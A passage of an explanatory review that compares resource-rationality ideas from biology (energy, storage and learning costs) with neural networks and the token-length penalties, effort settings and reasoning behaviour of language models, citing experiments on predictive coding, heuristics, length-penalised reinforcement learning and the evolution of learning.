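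The time a network takes to learn a mechanism most resembles building cost, since both are spent before the mechanism is useful. But every animal has to grow its own eyes, whereas engineers can train a network once and copy it at almost no cost. With more data and longer training, networks can also learn solutions that take longer to find, and a solution that is hard to find may be easy to run and store.

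### Putting an energy price back

In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network would develop predictive coding if its loss did include a penalty for activity. In predictive coding, the brain predicts its sensory input and suppresses whatever it predicted correctly, leaving mainly the surprises to process.

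Ali and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks of 784 units, one for each pixel of a small image of a handwritten digit. The images arrived in numerical order from a random starting digit, with 0 following 9. Each pixel fed its unit through a fixed connection, so training could not save energy by shutting out the input. Training could change only the connections between units, and its sole objective was to reduce each unit's preactivation, which is the unit's total input before the ReLU. The researchers chose this quantity to represent the energy the cortex uses for both firing and synaptic transmission.

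If x is the signal from the pixel and p the signal from the other units, the penalty is the size of x + p, which is smallest when p = −x. The networks therefore learned to cancel the next digit before it arrived, and did so more precisely as the sequence went on. Ali and colleagues accept that saving energy and predicting the input are almost the same thing in this setup, so prediction was close to being the training objective itself.

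The division of work among the networks' units was less predictable. About 17 units, mostly at the edges of the image where pixels are nearly always black, specialised in prediction, and about 550 responded to surprising digits. When Ali and colleagues disabled the prediction units, the networks no longer improved their predictions during the sequence and cancelled only a blurred average digit. Disabling the same number of other units had little effect. A similar division appeared with colour photographs, although those networks averaged only about two prediction units out of 3,072.

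The result depended on what the penalty covered. Networks penalised only for their units' output had quieter units but very strong inhibitory connections, used more energy in total and didn't make sharp predictions. Adding a penalty on squared weights brought their energy use down to a competitive level, but they still relied on broad inhibition. *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model* (Zhang, Chitic and Bohté, 2025) extended the approach to units that communicate through brief pulses, as real neurons do.

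Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, used the same energy penalty on a harder problem. Their network received seven patches of a photograph in an order that imitated human eye movements, together with the direction and distance of each movement. It learned to suppress the patch that the next movement would reveal. To do this, it combined the movements into a position within the whole image, which a linear readout could recover almost perfectly (R² of 0.91 horizontally and 0.93 vertically, where 1 is perfect). Disabling the 22 units, out of 4,096, that most strongly encoded this position raised the network's energy use, whereas disabling 22 random units made no notable difference.

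Nortmann and colleagues also trained networks on more ordinary objectives. Some learned to name the objects in a scene, and others learned to give similar internal responses to patches of the same scene. Both kinds used more energy and had no comparable code for position. This is some of the most direct evidence that ordinary training doesn't impose the energy penalty that Nortmann and colleagues added. It isn't conclusive, because neither objective required the network to predict the next patch, and the position code may be missing for that reason.

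A cleaner test keeps the task the same and removes the penalty on activity. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, which studies why many neurons respond to only one feature of the world. They first proved a result about neurons whose firing rates cannot be negative and whose activity uses energy. Suppose two units must represent two independent quantities, each of which varies evenly between −a and a. One unit could carry 0.8 of the first quantity minus 0.6 of the second, and the other 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. Either mixture can fall as low as −1.4a, so each unit needs a constant boost of 1.4a to stay non-negative. If each unit carries a single quantity, a boost of a is enough. The total average squared activity is then about 2.7a² instead of 4.6a², although both arrangements carry the same information.

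Whittington and colleagues trained simple networks to produce outputs that depended on six hidden quantities mixed together in the input. With nonnegative activity and penalties on both activity and weights, each unit came to represent a single quantity. Removing any one of these conditions made the units mix the quantities. Without the weight penalty, for example, a network could lower its activity and make up for it with larger weights. A penalty that merely encouraged few units to be active did not separate the quantities. In deeper networks with more complicated inputs, only the later layers specialised.

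*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) describes the same contrast in networks trained to identify an object and its location. With nonnegative activity and an energy penalty, separate groups of units handled the two tasks. Without them, individual units responded to both. Whittington and Dorrell note that specialisation also requires the extreme values of different quantities to occur in enough combinations. If an object always stands in the same place, there is little benefit in representing the object and the place separately.

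### Putting a price on storage

The most direct link to heuristics comes from limiting how many bits a network can use. Binz and Endres trained recurrent networks on a simple gambling game, in which a player pulls one of two levers ten times and tries to find out which pays better. The networks underwent meta-learning, with each game as one episode. Training maximised

fit to the rewards − β × KL(weights, prior).

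Here the weights have a probability distribution instead of exact values. The KL divergence measures how far that distribution is from a prior that favours networks with few connections, and it is a theoretical minimum for the number of bits needed to store the weights. Unlike the exact bit count that Abudy and colleagues used, it changes smoothly, so gradient descent can reduce it. A larger β makes the network simpler.

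The most restricted networks mostly pulled whichever lever had the higher estimated payoff. Networks with looser limits played better and explored in a more sophisticated way, taking into account how uncertain the estimates were. Binz and Endres compared the networks with 44 people who had each played 20 such games. As a group, the limited networks predicted the choices of 42 of them better than a rule based only on estimated payoffs, and networks with different limits fitted different people. This doesn't show that people follow any of the heuristics that psychologists have named.

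Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, found two of those heuristics with a similar method. Their task was to use four numerical features to judge which of two options was better. The importance of each feature stayed the same for ten choices and then changed, and the correct answer appeared after each choice. The ideal method estimates a weight for each feature and compares the options' weighted sums.

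Binz and colleagues trained the same kind of network in three environments. When the features always appeared in order of importance, the limited network relied almost entirely on the first one. This is one-reason decision-making, a close relative of the take-the-best heuristic. When the order was unknown but higher values were always better, it gave all four features equal weight, which is another known heuristic. When it had neither kind of information, it weighted the features differently, and no recognisable heuristic appeared. So penalizing storage produces a simple rule only when the environment has a structure that a short rule can exploit.

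Networks trained without the penalty leaned towards the same two heuristics in the first few choices, but later moved to weighted combinations. Binz and colleagues conclude that explaining heuristics requires limited resources as well as adaptation to an environment. People behaved much like the networks trained with the penalty. One-reason decision-making best described 23 of the 28 students who knew the order of importance, and equal weighting best described all 24 students who knew only that higher values were better. The students could see every feature without searching, so the effort of looking up information cannot explain why they ignored some of it.

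In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) applied a penalty on description length to only part of an agent. One network chose the actions, and a second, which had to keep its description short, supplied default actions. The first network could override these defaults but was penalized for doing so. The agent had to reach one of two goals, depending on a cue, and one goal came up more often than the other. When the researchers removed the unrestricted network, the agent always went to the more common goal, because the description-length penalty had led the second network to ignore the cue and learn a habit. In other tests, an agent with this penalty found routes to new goals in fewer attempts than one without it.

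### Does ordinary training already impose a price?

In all these experiments, researchers added the penalty to the loss themselves, and it did not reduce the computation the hardware had to do. After training, the networks of Ali and colleagues still needed 784 × 784 multiplications at every step for the connections between units. The savings would matter to a brain, but they made no difference to the computer. The experiments therefore show that a penalty can produce prediction units, specialised units and some heuristics when the environment is suitable, but not that a penalty must have been present whenever a network has such features.

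Heuristics can also arise without any penalty on computation. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that Bayesian inference produces take-the-best and equal weighting (which they call tallying) when its prior assumptions are infinitely strong. As those assumptions weaken, the heuristics gradually turn into ordinary regression, which uses all the information. Models between these extremes performed best. A network could therefore behave heuristically just because its training gave it strong assumptions about its environment.

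The penalty used by Binz and Endres can also be read as a limit on data. They point out that training with a penalty of strength β on N data points is equivalent to ordinary approximate Bayesian inference on N/β data points. With β = 4, the network behaves as if it had seen only a quarter of its data. Because the same mathematics describes an agent with little storage and an agent with little experience, the results show that either could lead people or networks to heuristics, but do not show which did.

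Someone who thinks the biological models apply could reply that limited size already acts as a penalty on computing in ordinary networks. There is some support for this. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work in which Dasgupta and colleagues restricted the number of a network's hidden units and reproduced human biases in judging probabilities. Binz and colleagues treat this as an alternative to restricting the network's bits. Some standard losses also include something like an energy penalty. Whittington and colleagues did not need to add an activity penalty when they trained variational autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, because the usual loss for these networks already has a term that keeps activity small. ReLU units and weight decay, two of the conditions for specialisation in their other experiments, are also common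 in ordinary training.

How far the reply succeeds depends on whether a network is short of room. The image classifiers that lost most of their weights with little effect on accuracy had room to spare, at least by the end of training, so another weight would have helped them very little. A language model trained on far more text than its weights can store is more likely to be short of room, and it may well treat rare material crudely as a result. But this is a limit on storage across everything the network can do, and it is the same whether a particular question is trivial or difficult. The prediction that effort follows stakes and difficulty needs a penalty that grows with each extra step spent on a question, and a standard network has no such penalty until it starts to write out its reasoning.

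## What does the price of running a model do to the way it reasons?

Long reasoning costs more to run than short reasoning because each token takes another forward pass. Developers can include that cost in the reward during reinforcement learning. After training, developers and customers can limit how much a model writes with a token cap or an effort setting. They can also choose among trained models and stop using those that cost too much for what they do.

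Only the reward changes the weights directly. A cap cuts an answer short without changing them, and a customer who switches to a cheaper model leaves the old one unchanged.

### Caps, effort settings and customers

Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes a hard and a soft control on token use. The hard control caps the total tokens in a reply, including reasoning, and generation stops at the cap even if the answer is incomplete. The soft control is an effort setting with levels from low to max, which Anthropic describes as guidance that doesn't guarantee a particular number of tokens. At low effort, Claude skips written reasoning on simple tasks, and at max, the length of its reasoning is unconstrained. At every level, Claude adapts its reasoning to the task, so it may answer a factual question immediately but reason at length about a difficult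 debugging task. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens even when the interface hides them.

The cap acts on the model from outside, whereas Anthropic's system applies the effort setting by writing the chosen level into the prompt. A line in a prompt reliably changes the length of reasoning only if training has linked the two. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* compares how several developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, create that link. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a Chinese model family, tests three modes called Non-Think, High and Max. According to Raschka, DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each mode, with a smaller length penalty for Max than for High, and then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, takes an effort number between 0 and 1, and lower numbers came with a larger penalty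 per token during training.

The Chinese company Moonshot used a harsher rule for its model Kimi K3. It estimated a token budget for each training problem. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, but any answer over budget, even a correct one, earned −1. All these models have an effort setting that lets the customer choose among penalties on token use that were already applied in training.

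Customers can also spend more by choosing a larger model. Raschka shows that a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at high effort sometimes matches a larger version at low effort. Prices were falling in 2026, and *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Martindale, 2026) reported that competition was pushing companies to cut costs. This pressure affects the weights only if a developer responds by training the next model differently, for example with a stronger length penalty.

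### A price on each token

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, set out the standard way of adding a length penalty:

reward = 1 − γL for a correct answer of L tokens, and 0 for a wrong answer,

where γ is the price of one token.

Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways. A short attempt takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 70% of the time, and a long one takes 4,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time. Their average rewards are

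short: 0.7 × (1 − 1,000γ) = 0.7 − 700γ

long: 0.9 × (1 − 4,000γ) = 0.9 − 3,600γ.

When γ is 0, the long attempt scores 0.2 higher than the short one. The short attempt scores higher once 2,900γ exceeds 0.2, or when γ is above about 0.00007. At γ = 0.00003, the long attempt scores 0.79 and the short one 0.68. At γ = 0.0001, the long attempt scores 0.54 and the short one 0.63. This is the biologists' inequality with tokens in place of energy.

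However, this reward doesn't penalize length when the answer is wrong. That makes little difference in the example, where penalizing wrong answers too would only move the threshold from 0.000069 to 0.000067. It matters a great deal on problems that the model rarely solves. Suppose 20,000 tokens of work bring a 5% chance of success, and γ is 0.00003. The average reward for trying is 0.05 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.02, which is better than the zero for giving up at once. If failed attempts were also penalized for length, the average would be 0.05 − 0.6, or −0.55, and giving up would be far better. A predator that chases prey all afternoon uses energy even if it catches nothing, but the standard reward gives a model no comparable reason to abandon a hopeless problem.

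The exemption also lowers the average penalty per token on hard problems. An extra token reduces the reward only if the answer is correct, so the average penalty is γ multiplied by the chance of success. It is four times as large on a problem that the model solves 80% of the time as on one that it solves 20% of the time.

### Reasoning without a price

Zhai, Yan and colleagues argue in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) that overlong reasoning results from rewards that ignore length. In their mathematical model, a reasoner needs K successful steps to reach the correct answer. At each moment it can attempt a step, which succeeds with probability p, write filler, or stop and answer. They state a theorem that, without a penalty on length, no strategy with a finite average stopping time is optimal.

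The theorem holds only if the reasoner cannot be sure that it has finished, a condition its statement leaves out. In that case, one more attempt always adds a little to its chance of success. A reasoner that could tell when it had completed K steps would stop at that point, after K/p attempts on average, and would always be right. A weaker claim holds without the condition. If length is not penalized, filler after the answer does not lower the reward, so the reward does not train the reasoner to remove it.

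To measure the filler, they took 1,880 correct solutions by four reasoning models, cut each one off after its first step, its second step and so on, and made the model answer from what remained. Between 61% and 93% of the steps, depending on the model and problem set, came after the model could already give the correct answer. When GPT-4o mini answered from the shortened solutions instead, the range was 31% to 60%. Some of these problems were easy enough for the models to answer after a single step, which inflates the figures. On the hardest problems in one set, 46% to 85% of the steps were still unnecessary by this measure.

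Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, used a stricter test on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights. He stopped its reasoning every 2,048 tokens, asked for an answer, and looked for the point after which every answer matched the final one. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the reasoning tokens came after that point, and on a second, broader set, 64% did.

### What a price removes

When the reward does penalize computation, models quickly drop reasoning, including some that was useful. Peng and colleagues trained a small 1.5-billion-weight model in several ways and tested it on school word problems and competition mathematics.

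| Training | School problems: accuracy | School problems: tokens | Competition problems: accuracy | Competition problems: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| No length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Standard length penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Repaired length penalty | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

Peng and colleagues give two explanations for the damage. One is that exempting wrong answers from the length penalty distorts the comparison between answers. The usual training method generates a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and both are 4,000 tokens long. Since they are equally long, neither should be penalized relative to the other. But the six wrong answers count as having no length, so the average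 length in the comparison is 1,000 tokens, and both correct answers look 3,000 tokens too long.

Their other explanation is that one fixed penalty is too strict for hard problems and too lenient for easy ones. Their results fit this badly. The standard penalty removed 75% of the tokens on school problems but only 16% on competition problems, and accuracy fell most on the school problems. The second model they trained also lost more accuracy on school problems (9.7 points) than on competition problems (3.6 points). The lower effective penalty per token on hard problems would explain this pattern. The training set might also explain it, because it consisted entirely of competition problems and the model had to apply the shorter reasoning it learned there to easier ones.

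The model may be losing accuracy because the reward favors shorter answers, even when more of them are wrong. Assuming correct answers are about as long as the average answer, the shorter and less accurate model earns more reward on school problems than the model trained without a penalty once γ is above about 0.00007. Above that value, a model should give up nine points of accuracy to save 1,500 tokens if it is to maximize reward. This would fit the biological prediction that information goes unused when the energy needed to process it outweighs the benefit, with the designer's γ in place of the body's energy.

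Researchers have tried several fixes. Peng and colleagues compare a correct answer's length only with the lengths of other correct answers, and weaken the penalty on questions that the model often gets wrong. On school problems, this matched the accuracy of training without a penalty while using 37% fewer tokens. With their second model, accuracy on competition problems still fell slightly, from 31.1% to 29.8%.

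Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, object that a uniform penalty falls equally on necessary and unnecessary steps. They divided a 7-billion-weight model's reasoning into segments at moments of high uncertainty, often marked by words such as "wait" and "maybe". Removing the last segment saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, but removing the last four saved 67.4% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Their method penalises only uncertain tokens that appear after an answer has passed the length of the shortest correct one in its group of answers. It shortened reasoning by up to 52.9% and raised average accuracy by up to 3.8 points.

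Other fixes adjust the pressure to save computation to suit each problem. *e1* (Kleinman, Trager and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reason for a chosen fraction of its current average length on each question, which made reasoning two to three times shorter with no loss of performance. *CARE-PO* (2026) does something similar for AI agents that call external tools such as search engines. It estimates in advance how many calls a task needs, so one more call adds a penalty of a third of a unit on a task that needs three calls and a tenth of a unit on a task that needs ten.

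These methods make effort follow difficulty partly because their designers made the penalty on effort depend on difficulty. A calorie is worth the same to an animal whether its prey is easy or hard to catch, and difficulty affects only the benefit of spending it. A better test of the biological prediction would use the same incentive for every problem and check whether effort still adjusts to difficulty.

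Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) come close to that test in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*. They first taught models to answer either directly or after written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with a fixed bonus for correct direct answers. Before the bonus, their 1.5-billion-weight model answered directly on 42% of a standard set of mathematics problems and on about 50% of much harder competition problems, so its choice didn't follow difficulty. The fixed bonus was enough to change that. Afterwards the model answered directly on 70% of the standard set and on only 4% to 5% of the competition problems. It used 40.6% fewer tokens than a model that always reasoned, and its accuracy was 3.7 points higher.

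Lorup shortened a model's reasoning by training it on selected examples, without penalizing length. He had Qwen3.5-9B produce four answers to each training problem, then trained it further on the two shortest correct ones, plus a small share of answers that combined several attempts. After two rounds, the model used 34% fewer tokens on 8,983 new problems, and its accuracy was within one point of the original's. Of the reasoning tokens it saved, 86% came after the answer had settled. But when Lorup let both models run to 80,000 tokens, the trained model solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems than the original. The training had removed some capacity that mattered only on the longest problems, and a test with a lower token limit had not shown the loss.

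### When to stop thinking

Removing needless reasoning in training is easier than recognising it at the time. The theory of rational metareasoning, which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out in 1991, describes how an ideal reasoner would do it. Its central quantity, the value of a computation, is

(expected value of the best action after it) − (value of the best action now) − (cost of the computation).

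*Learning to select computations* (2017) describes a reasoner that carries out the computation with the highest value, and stops and acts when none has a positive value. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a token costs 0.0001, and the reasoner's best guess has a 60% chance of being right. If 500 more tokens would raise that chance to 70%, the gain of 0.10 exceeds the cost of 0.05 and the reasoner should continue. If the next 500 would raise it only to 73%, the gain of 0.03 is less than the cost and the reasoner should stop.

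A reasoner that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. The first 500 tokens of a proof may leave its best guess unchanged and still be necessary for the next 500 to succeed. Oh and Gobet describe later psychological models that account for this by counting the further computations that each computation makes possible.

The training reward in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) measures the benefit of reasoning on a logarithmic scale. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 90% adds 0.59 to the reward, and raising it from 90% to 99% adds 0.10. If the reward subtracts 0.25 for 500 tokens of reasoning, writing them increases the total in the first case and decreases it in the second. Unlike the standard length penalty, this reward penalizes reasoning whether or not it leads to the correct answer.

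A model in use can't check its answer against the correct one. Lorup tested a rule that stops Qwen3.5-9B once three successive forced answers agree, and it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 points. Stopping as soon as the answer settled would have left every answer unchanged and used 35% to 44% of the tokens, but that point can only be identified in hindsight. So part of what looks like waste afterwards was a reasonable precaution against a wrong answer.

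### A change of method with no price in the reward

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, asked whether models economise even when their reward doesn't encourage it. They gave four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families 3,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists 3 to 16 variables that can be on or off, with records of their settings and the outcome. Two of the variables determine the outcome through a known rule, such as "both must be on", and the model has to identify the pair.

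One method is to check a pair against all the records and move on to the next pair if it fails. Another is to go through the records one at a time and eliminate every pair that contradicts the current record. Testing pairs requires little memory, whereas elimination requires keeping a list of the remaining pairs. When there were only three variables, and so three possible pairs, the models mostly tested pairs. They used elimination more as the number of variables grew.

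The models' strategy also depended on the rule. With 16 variables there are 120 possible pairs. If eight variables are on in a record and the outcome is positive, 28 pairs remain possible when the rule requires both variables to be on. Under exclusive or (XOR), where exactly one of the two must be on, 64 remain. Elimination is therefore less efficient with XOR, and the models used it less. On XOR puzzles, the DeepSeek models shifted towards elimination only moderately, and the Qwen models hardly at all. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges when models reason at length, without any reward for saving computation.

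The change of method is better supported than that explanation. The paper's best statistical model, which used the number of possible pairs, the number of records and the interaction between them, had a pseudo R² of 0.16, where 0 means no explanatory power. Such measures tend to be lower than an ordinary R², but much of the variation between puzzles remained unexplained. Some of it is noise, because another language model classified the methods and matched human labels only 86% of the time. The statistical model also left out the logical rule, although the contrast between rules is central to the paper's interpretation.

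Several other explanations would produce the same pattern. Elimination may be less error-prone when there are many pairs, in which case a reward for accuracy alone would favour it. The models may also reproduce what people write, since people solving puzzles on paper tend to try the possibilities when the puzzle is small and rule them out when it is large. Hu and colleagues also raise the possibility that longer reasoning reflects limits on a network's ability to keep track of intermediate results, rather than a sensible use of resources.

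Training can put pressure on length even when the reward doesn't penalise it. Xu and colleagues point out that the standard training algorithm divides each answer's influence on the weights by its length, which favours short answers. Training also sets a maximum length, and a model that reaches it before answering earns no reward. The puzzle results therefore show that models use different methods for different problems, which is compatible with resource rationality but doesn't establish it.

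### Reasoning tokens and human response times

De Varda and colleagues, a team led by the MIT neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, found that reasoning models used more tokens on problems that took people longer (*PNAS*, reported by MIT News in November 2025). *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives correlations with average human response times ranging from 0.34 to 0.89 across seven kinds of task, including arithmetic, logic and analogies. Fedorenko told Michalowski (2025), in *The cost of thinking*, that the people who build these models don't care whether they think like humans, and called the convergence "really quite striking".

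Later studies found a similar match on some tasks but not others. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Longer problems take people longer to read, so the researchers removed the effect of length. A clear correlation remained for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general correspondence between tokens and human response times.

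Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, compared two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings on six tasks. The match with human times was almost the same at every setting. They infer that the match comes from training and doesn't depend on how much reasoning the user asks for.

A correlation of this kind is weak evidence that a system weighs benefits against costs. Multiplying six-digit numbers takes a person or a machine more steps than multiplying two-digit numbers, even if neither has any reason to save effort. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several mental abilities, reports that token use rises roughly exponentially with difficulty in essentially every model, whatever its effort setting. Almost any procedure that works through a problem would behave somewhat like this.

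The difference between models and people is clearer when the problem is too hard. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) contrasts people, who give up, with models, which carry on. We would expect models to do this under the standard reward, because a long failed attempt gets the same reward of zero as a short one.

### One budget for a whole exam

Stakes are a better test than difficulty of whether a system weighs benefits against costs. Such a system should reason longer about a question that becomes more valuable without becoming harder. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a single token budget for the whole exam. The models saw all the questions and their point values at the start and could work in any order, skip questions or return to them.

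The table gives the average correlations between the number of tokens used on a question and three of the question's properties. A value of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means no relationship.

| Questions in the exam | Position in the exam | Difficulty | Point value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and ran short of tokens for the later ones. Difficulty affected their effort less as the exam grew longer. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models react to difficulty once they start a question and don't plan for it. Part of the decline in difficulty's effect may come from running out of tokens, since in the longest exams half or more of the questions received none, however hard they were.

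Point value had almost no effect. For the five open models that Fan and colleagues ran themselves, the share of questions they worked on seriously fell from 80% in the shortest exams to 40% in the longest. In ten-question exams, about a third of the tokens went to questions the same model failed even with up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone.

Asking the models to plan their budget raised the share from 40% to 54% in the longest exams, but the extra effort did not go to the more valuable questions. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the least, the two strongest models still largely followed the order on the page, and they scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first. In the longest exams, all seven models scored lower than they would have with an equal share of the budget for each question, by five points on average. The comparison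 isn't exact, because answering each question separately also removes the distraction of the others.

The prediction that effort follows stakes and difficulty therefore partly holds. Models spend more effort on harder problems, though often only because those problems take more steps, and they adjust it better when training includes an incentive to save tokens. In these exams, stakes barely affected effort.

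This is probably because of how the models are trained. An animal draws on the same limited energy and time for everything it does, so an hour at a poor feeding site is an hour lost at a better one. A reasoning model usually trains on one question at a time, with a fresh allowance of tokens for each and a reward of 1 for every correct answer. No question is therefore worth more than another, and effort on one doesn't reduce what is left for the next. Fan and colleagues mention an exception, ROI-Reasoning, which trains models to solve or skip questions under a shared limit, though the models must still take the questions in a fixed order.

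## When does it pay to learn within a lifetime?

Training a model on one question at a time also doesn't reward it for finding out things that would help with the next one. Animals, however, often benefit later from what they learn now. A bird that spends a morning tasting unfamiliar berries eats badly that day but better for the rest of the season. Whether the tasting is worthwhile depends on how long the season lasts, whether the good berries stay good, and whether the bird could have hatched with the right preference.

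### Change between lifetimes and within them

The third prediction has an older form, which *On the Evolution of Learning* calls the "absolute fixity argument". Under this argument, learning should evolve in environments somewhere between completely fixed and completely unpredictable, but the argument doesn't specify where in that range.

In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens separated two kinds of persistence that the older argument combines. Persistence between generations is how far the conditions parents met still hold when their offspring are born. Persistence within a lifetime is how far the conditions an animal meets early still hold later. Learning does best when persistence is low between generations and high within a lifetime, so two environments that change equally often can favour opposite strategies, depending on when the changes happen.

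A small calculation, simpler than Stephens's own model, shows how the two combine. Suppose that at any time one of two foods is good, worth v, and the other is worth nothing. Let b be the probability that the food an animal's genes favour is the good one when it is born, and w the probability that the good food at one meal is still the good food at the next. One animal always eats what its genes favour. Another finds out at birth which food is good and eats that one for life. At the kth meal, the learner's average advantage is

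v(1 − b)(2w − 1)ᵏ.

The factor 1 − b is the chance that the genes are wrong, and (2w − 1)ᵏ is how much of the lesson still holds after k meals. Because the two are multiplied, learning gives almost no advantage if either is near zero. The table shows the total advantage over a life of 100 meals with v = 1, before subtracting anything for the time spent learning.

| Chance that the genes are right at birth | Good food never switches (w = 1) | Switches every 100 meals on average (w = 0.99) | Switches every 10 meals on average (w = 0.9) |
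|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 12.8 | 1.2 |

If finding out which food is good uses up three meals, learning is worthwhile in only two of the six cases. An animal could check again whenever the good food might have switched, but it would lose meals each time.

Experiments on fruit flies provide some support. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) bred flies for 30 generations while varying how reliable their experience was and how constant the best action was, and the combination of the two determined whether learning evolved. In a second experiment, over 40 generations, flies became better at learning about smells than about colours when smells were reliable, and better at learning about colours than about smells when colours were reliable. Both experiments are from *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, a doctoral thesis that Stephens supervised.

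In *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, Dridi and Lehmann (2016) accept the theory's claim that conditions must be predictable within a lifetime for learning to evolve. They dispute that conditions must also vary between generations, because an animal may meet more situations than it can store responses for.

### Learning takes time

In *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009), the cost of learning comes from the forager's behaviour, whereas early models often treated it as a fixed amount. The simulated forager moves between patches of food over a season of 4,000 time steps, and learning itself uses no energy. But to judge how rich the whole habitat is, the forager must visit more patches. It finds no food while it travels, and it may leave a good patch too soon.

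In this model, learning is most valuable when food levels change over the season and patches differ, because a fixed rule works badly in both cases. But learning is most efficient when patches are alike and little changes, and also when food turns up steadily. A reindeer carcass on the tundra is a large meal for an arctic fox but gives it little information about where the next one will be, whereas the fox can learn from regular catches on a bird cliff which parts are easier to hunt. When food turned up very irregularly, foragers that judged each patch by their success there did worse than those that left every patch after a fixed time, because that success was often misleading.

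The season in that model had a fixed length. Kozielska and Weissing (2024) varied the length of life in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*. They simulated 1,000 individuals, each with a ten-unit network that predicted the quality of a food from a cue such as its colour. An individual spent the first part of its life sampling foods and correcting its network, and the rest choosing what to eat. Selection acted on the network's initial weights, the number of steps spent learning, and the learning rate, which sets how much each mistake changes the network. The only penalty for learning was the time it took.

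When individuals lived for 500 steps and the environment changed every generation, the learning period evolved to a median of about 17 steps, or 3% of life. When the environment changed only slightly, once every 100 generations, selection kept the inborn network up to date, and individuals that never learned gathered more food than those that did. When individuals lived for only 50 steps, learning evolved less often, particularly where inborn responses could keep up with the changes. Those that did learn spent fewer steps on it, though a larger share of their lives, and chose food less well afterwards. The learning rate barely depended on lifespan.

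So a longer life made learning more likely and the learning period longer, as the fourth prediction requires, but each lesson did not change the network more. Other models differ even on the direction of lifespan's effect. Kozielska and Weissing describe an earlier model by Eliassen and colleagues in which animals that expect to live longer should invest more in learning. They also describe one by Liedtke and Fromhage in which learning shortens the time needed to handle food, and investment should be highest for short and intermediate lifespans. Complexity Science Hub's *Learning at the square root of environmental change* reports a model in which small, short-lived organisms have memories well tuned to their environment, because learning is a larger part of their total costs. The effect of lifespan therefore depends on what learning costs and what it improves.

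### Learning not to learn

*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) is the closest test of these ideas in networks trained by gradient descent. It uses a two-lever game similar to the one Binz and Endres used, but one lever always gives a reward of 0. The other gives rewards that vary around a mean μ. This mean stays the same for the T pulls of an episode, and each new episode draws a new μ from a normal distribution centred on −1 with standard deviation σp.

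An episode represents a lifetime, so T is the lifetime's length and σp measures how much conditions differ between lifetimes. A third quantity, σl, is the standard deviation of single payoffs around μ. The larger σl is, the more pulls the player needs to find out whether the uncertain lever is good.

Lange and Sprekeler consider a player that tries the uncertain lever n times, estimates μ, and then pulls whichever lever looks better until the end. The best number of trials is

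n* = the n that maximises −n + E[(T − n) × μ × P(μ̂ > 0)].

The first term is the average loss from n trials, since the uncertain lever pays −1 on average. The second is the average payoff from the remaining T − n pulls. P(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that the estimate μ̂ comes out positive, in which case the player stays with the uncertain lever, and E averages over the possible values of μ. The estimate is a weighted average of the prior guess of −1 and the average payoff r̄ in the trials:

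μ̂ = (−1/σp² + n r̄/σl²) / (1/σp² + n/σl²).

With few trials or noisy payoffs, the estimate stays close to −1, and the player goes back to the safe lever unless the results are very good.

An upper bound shows when no amount of cleverness can make learning worthwhile. Imagine a player who knows μ in advance and pulls the uncertain lever only if μ is positive. Its average gain per pull over always choosing the safe lever is

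σp φ(1/σp) − Φ(−1/σp),

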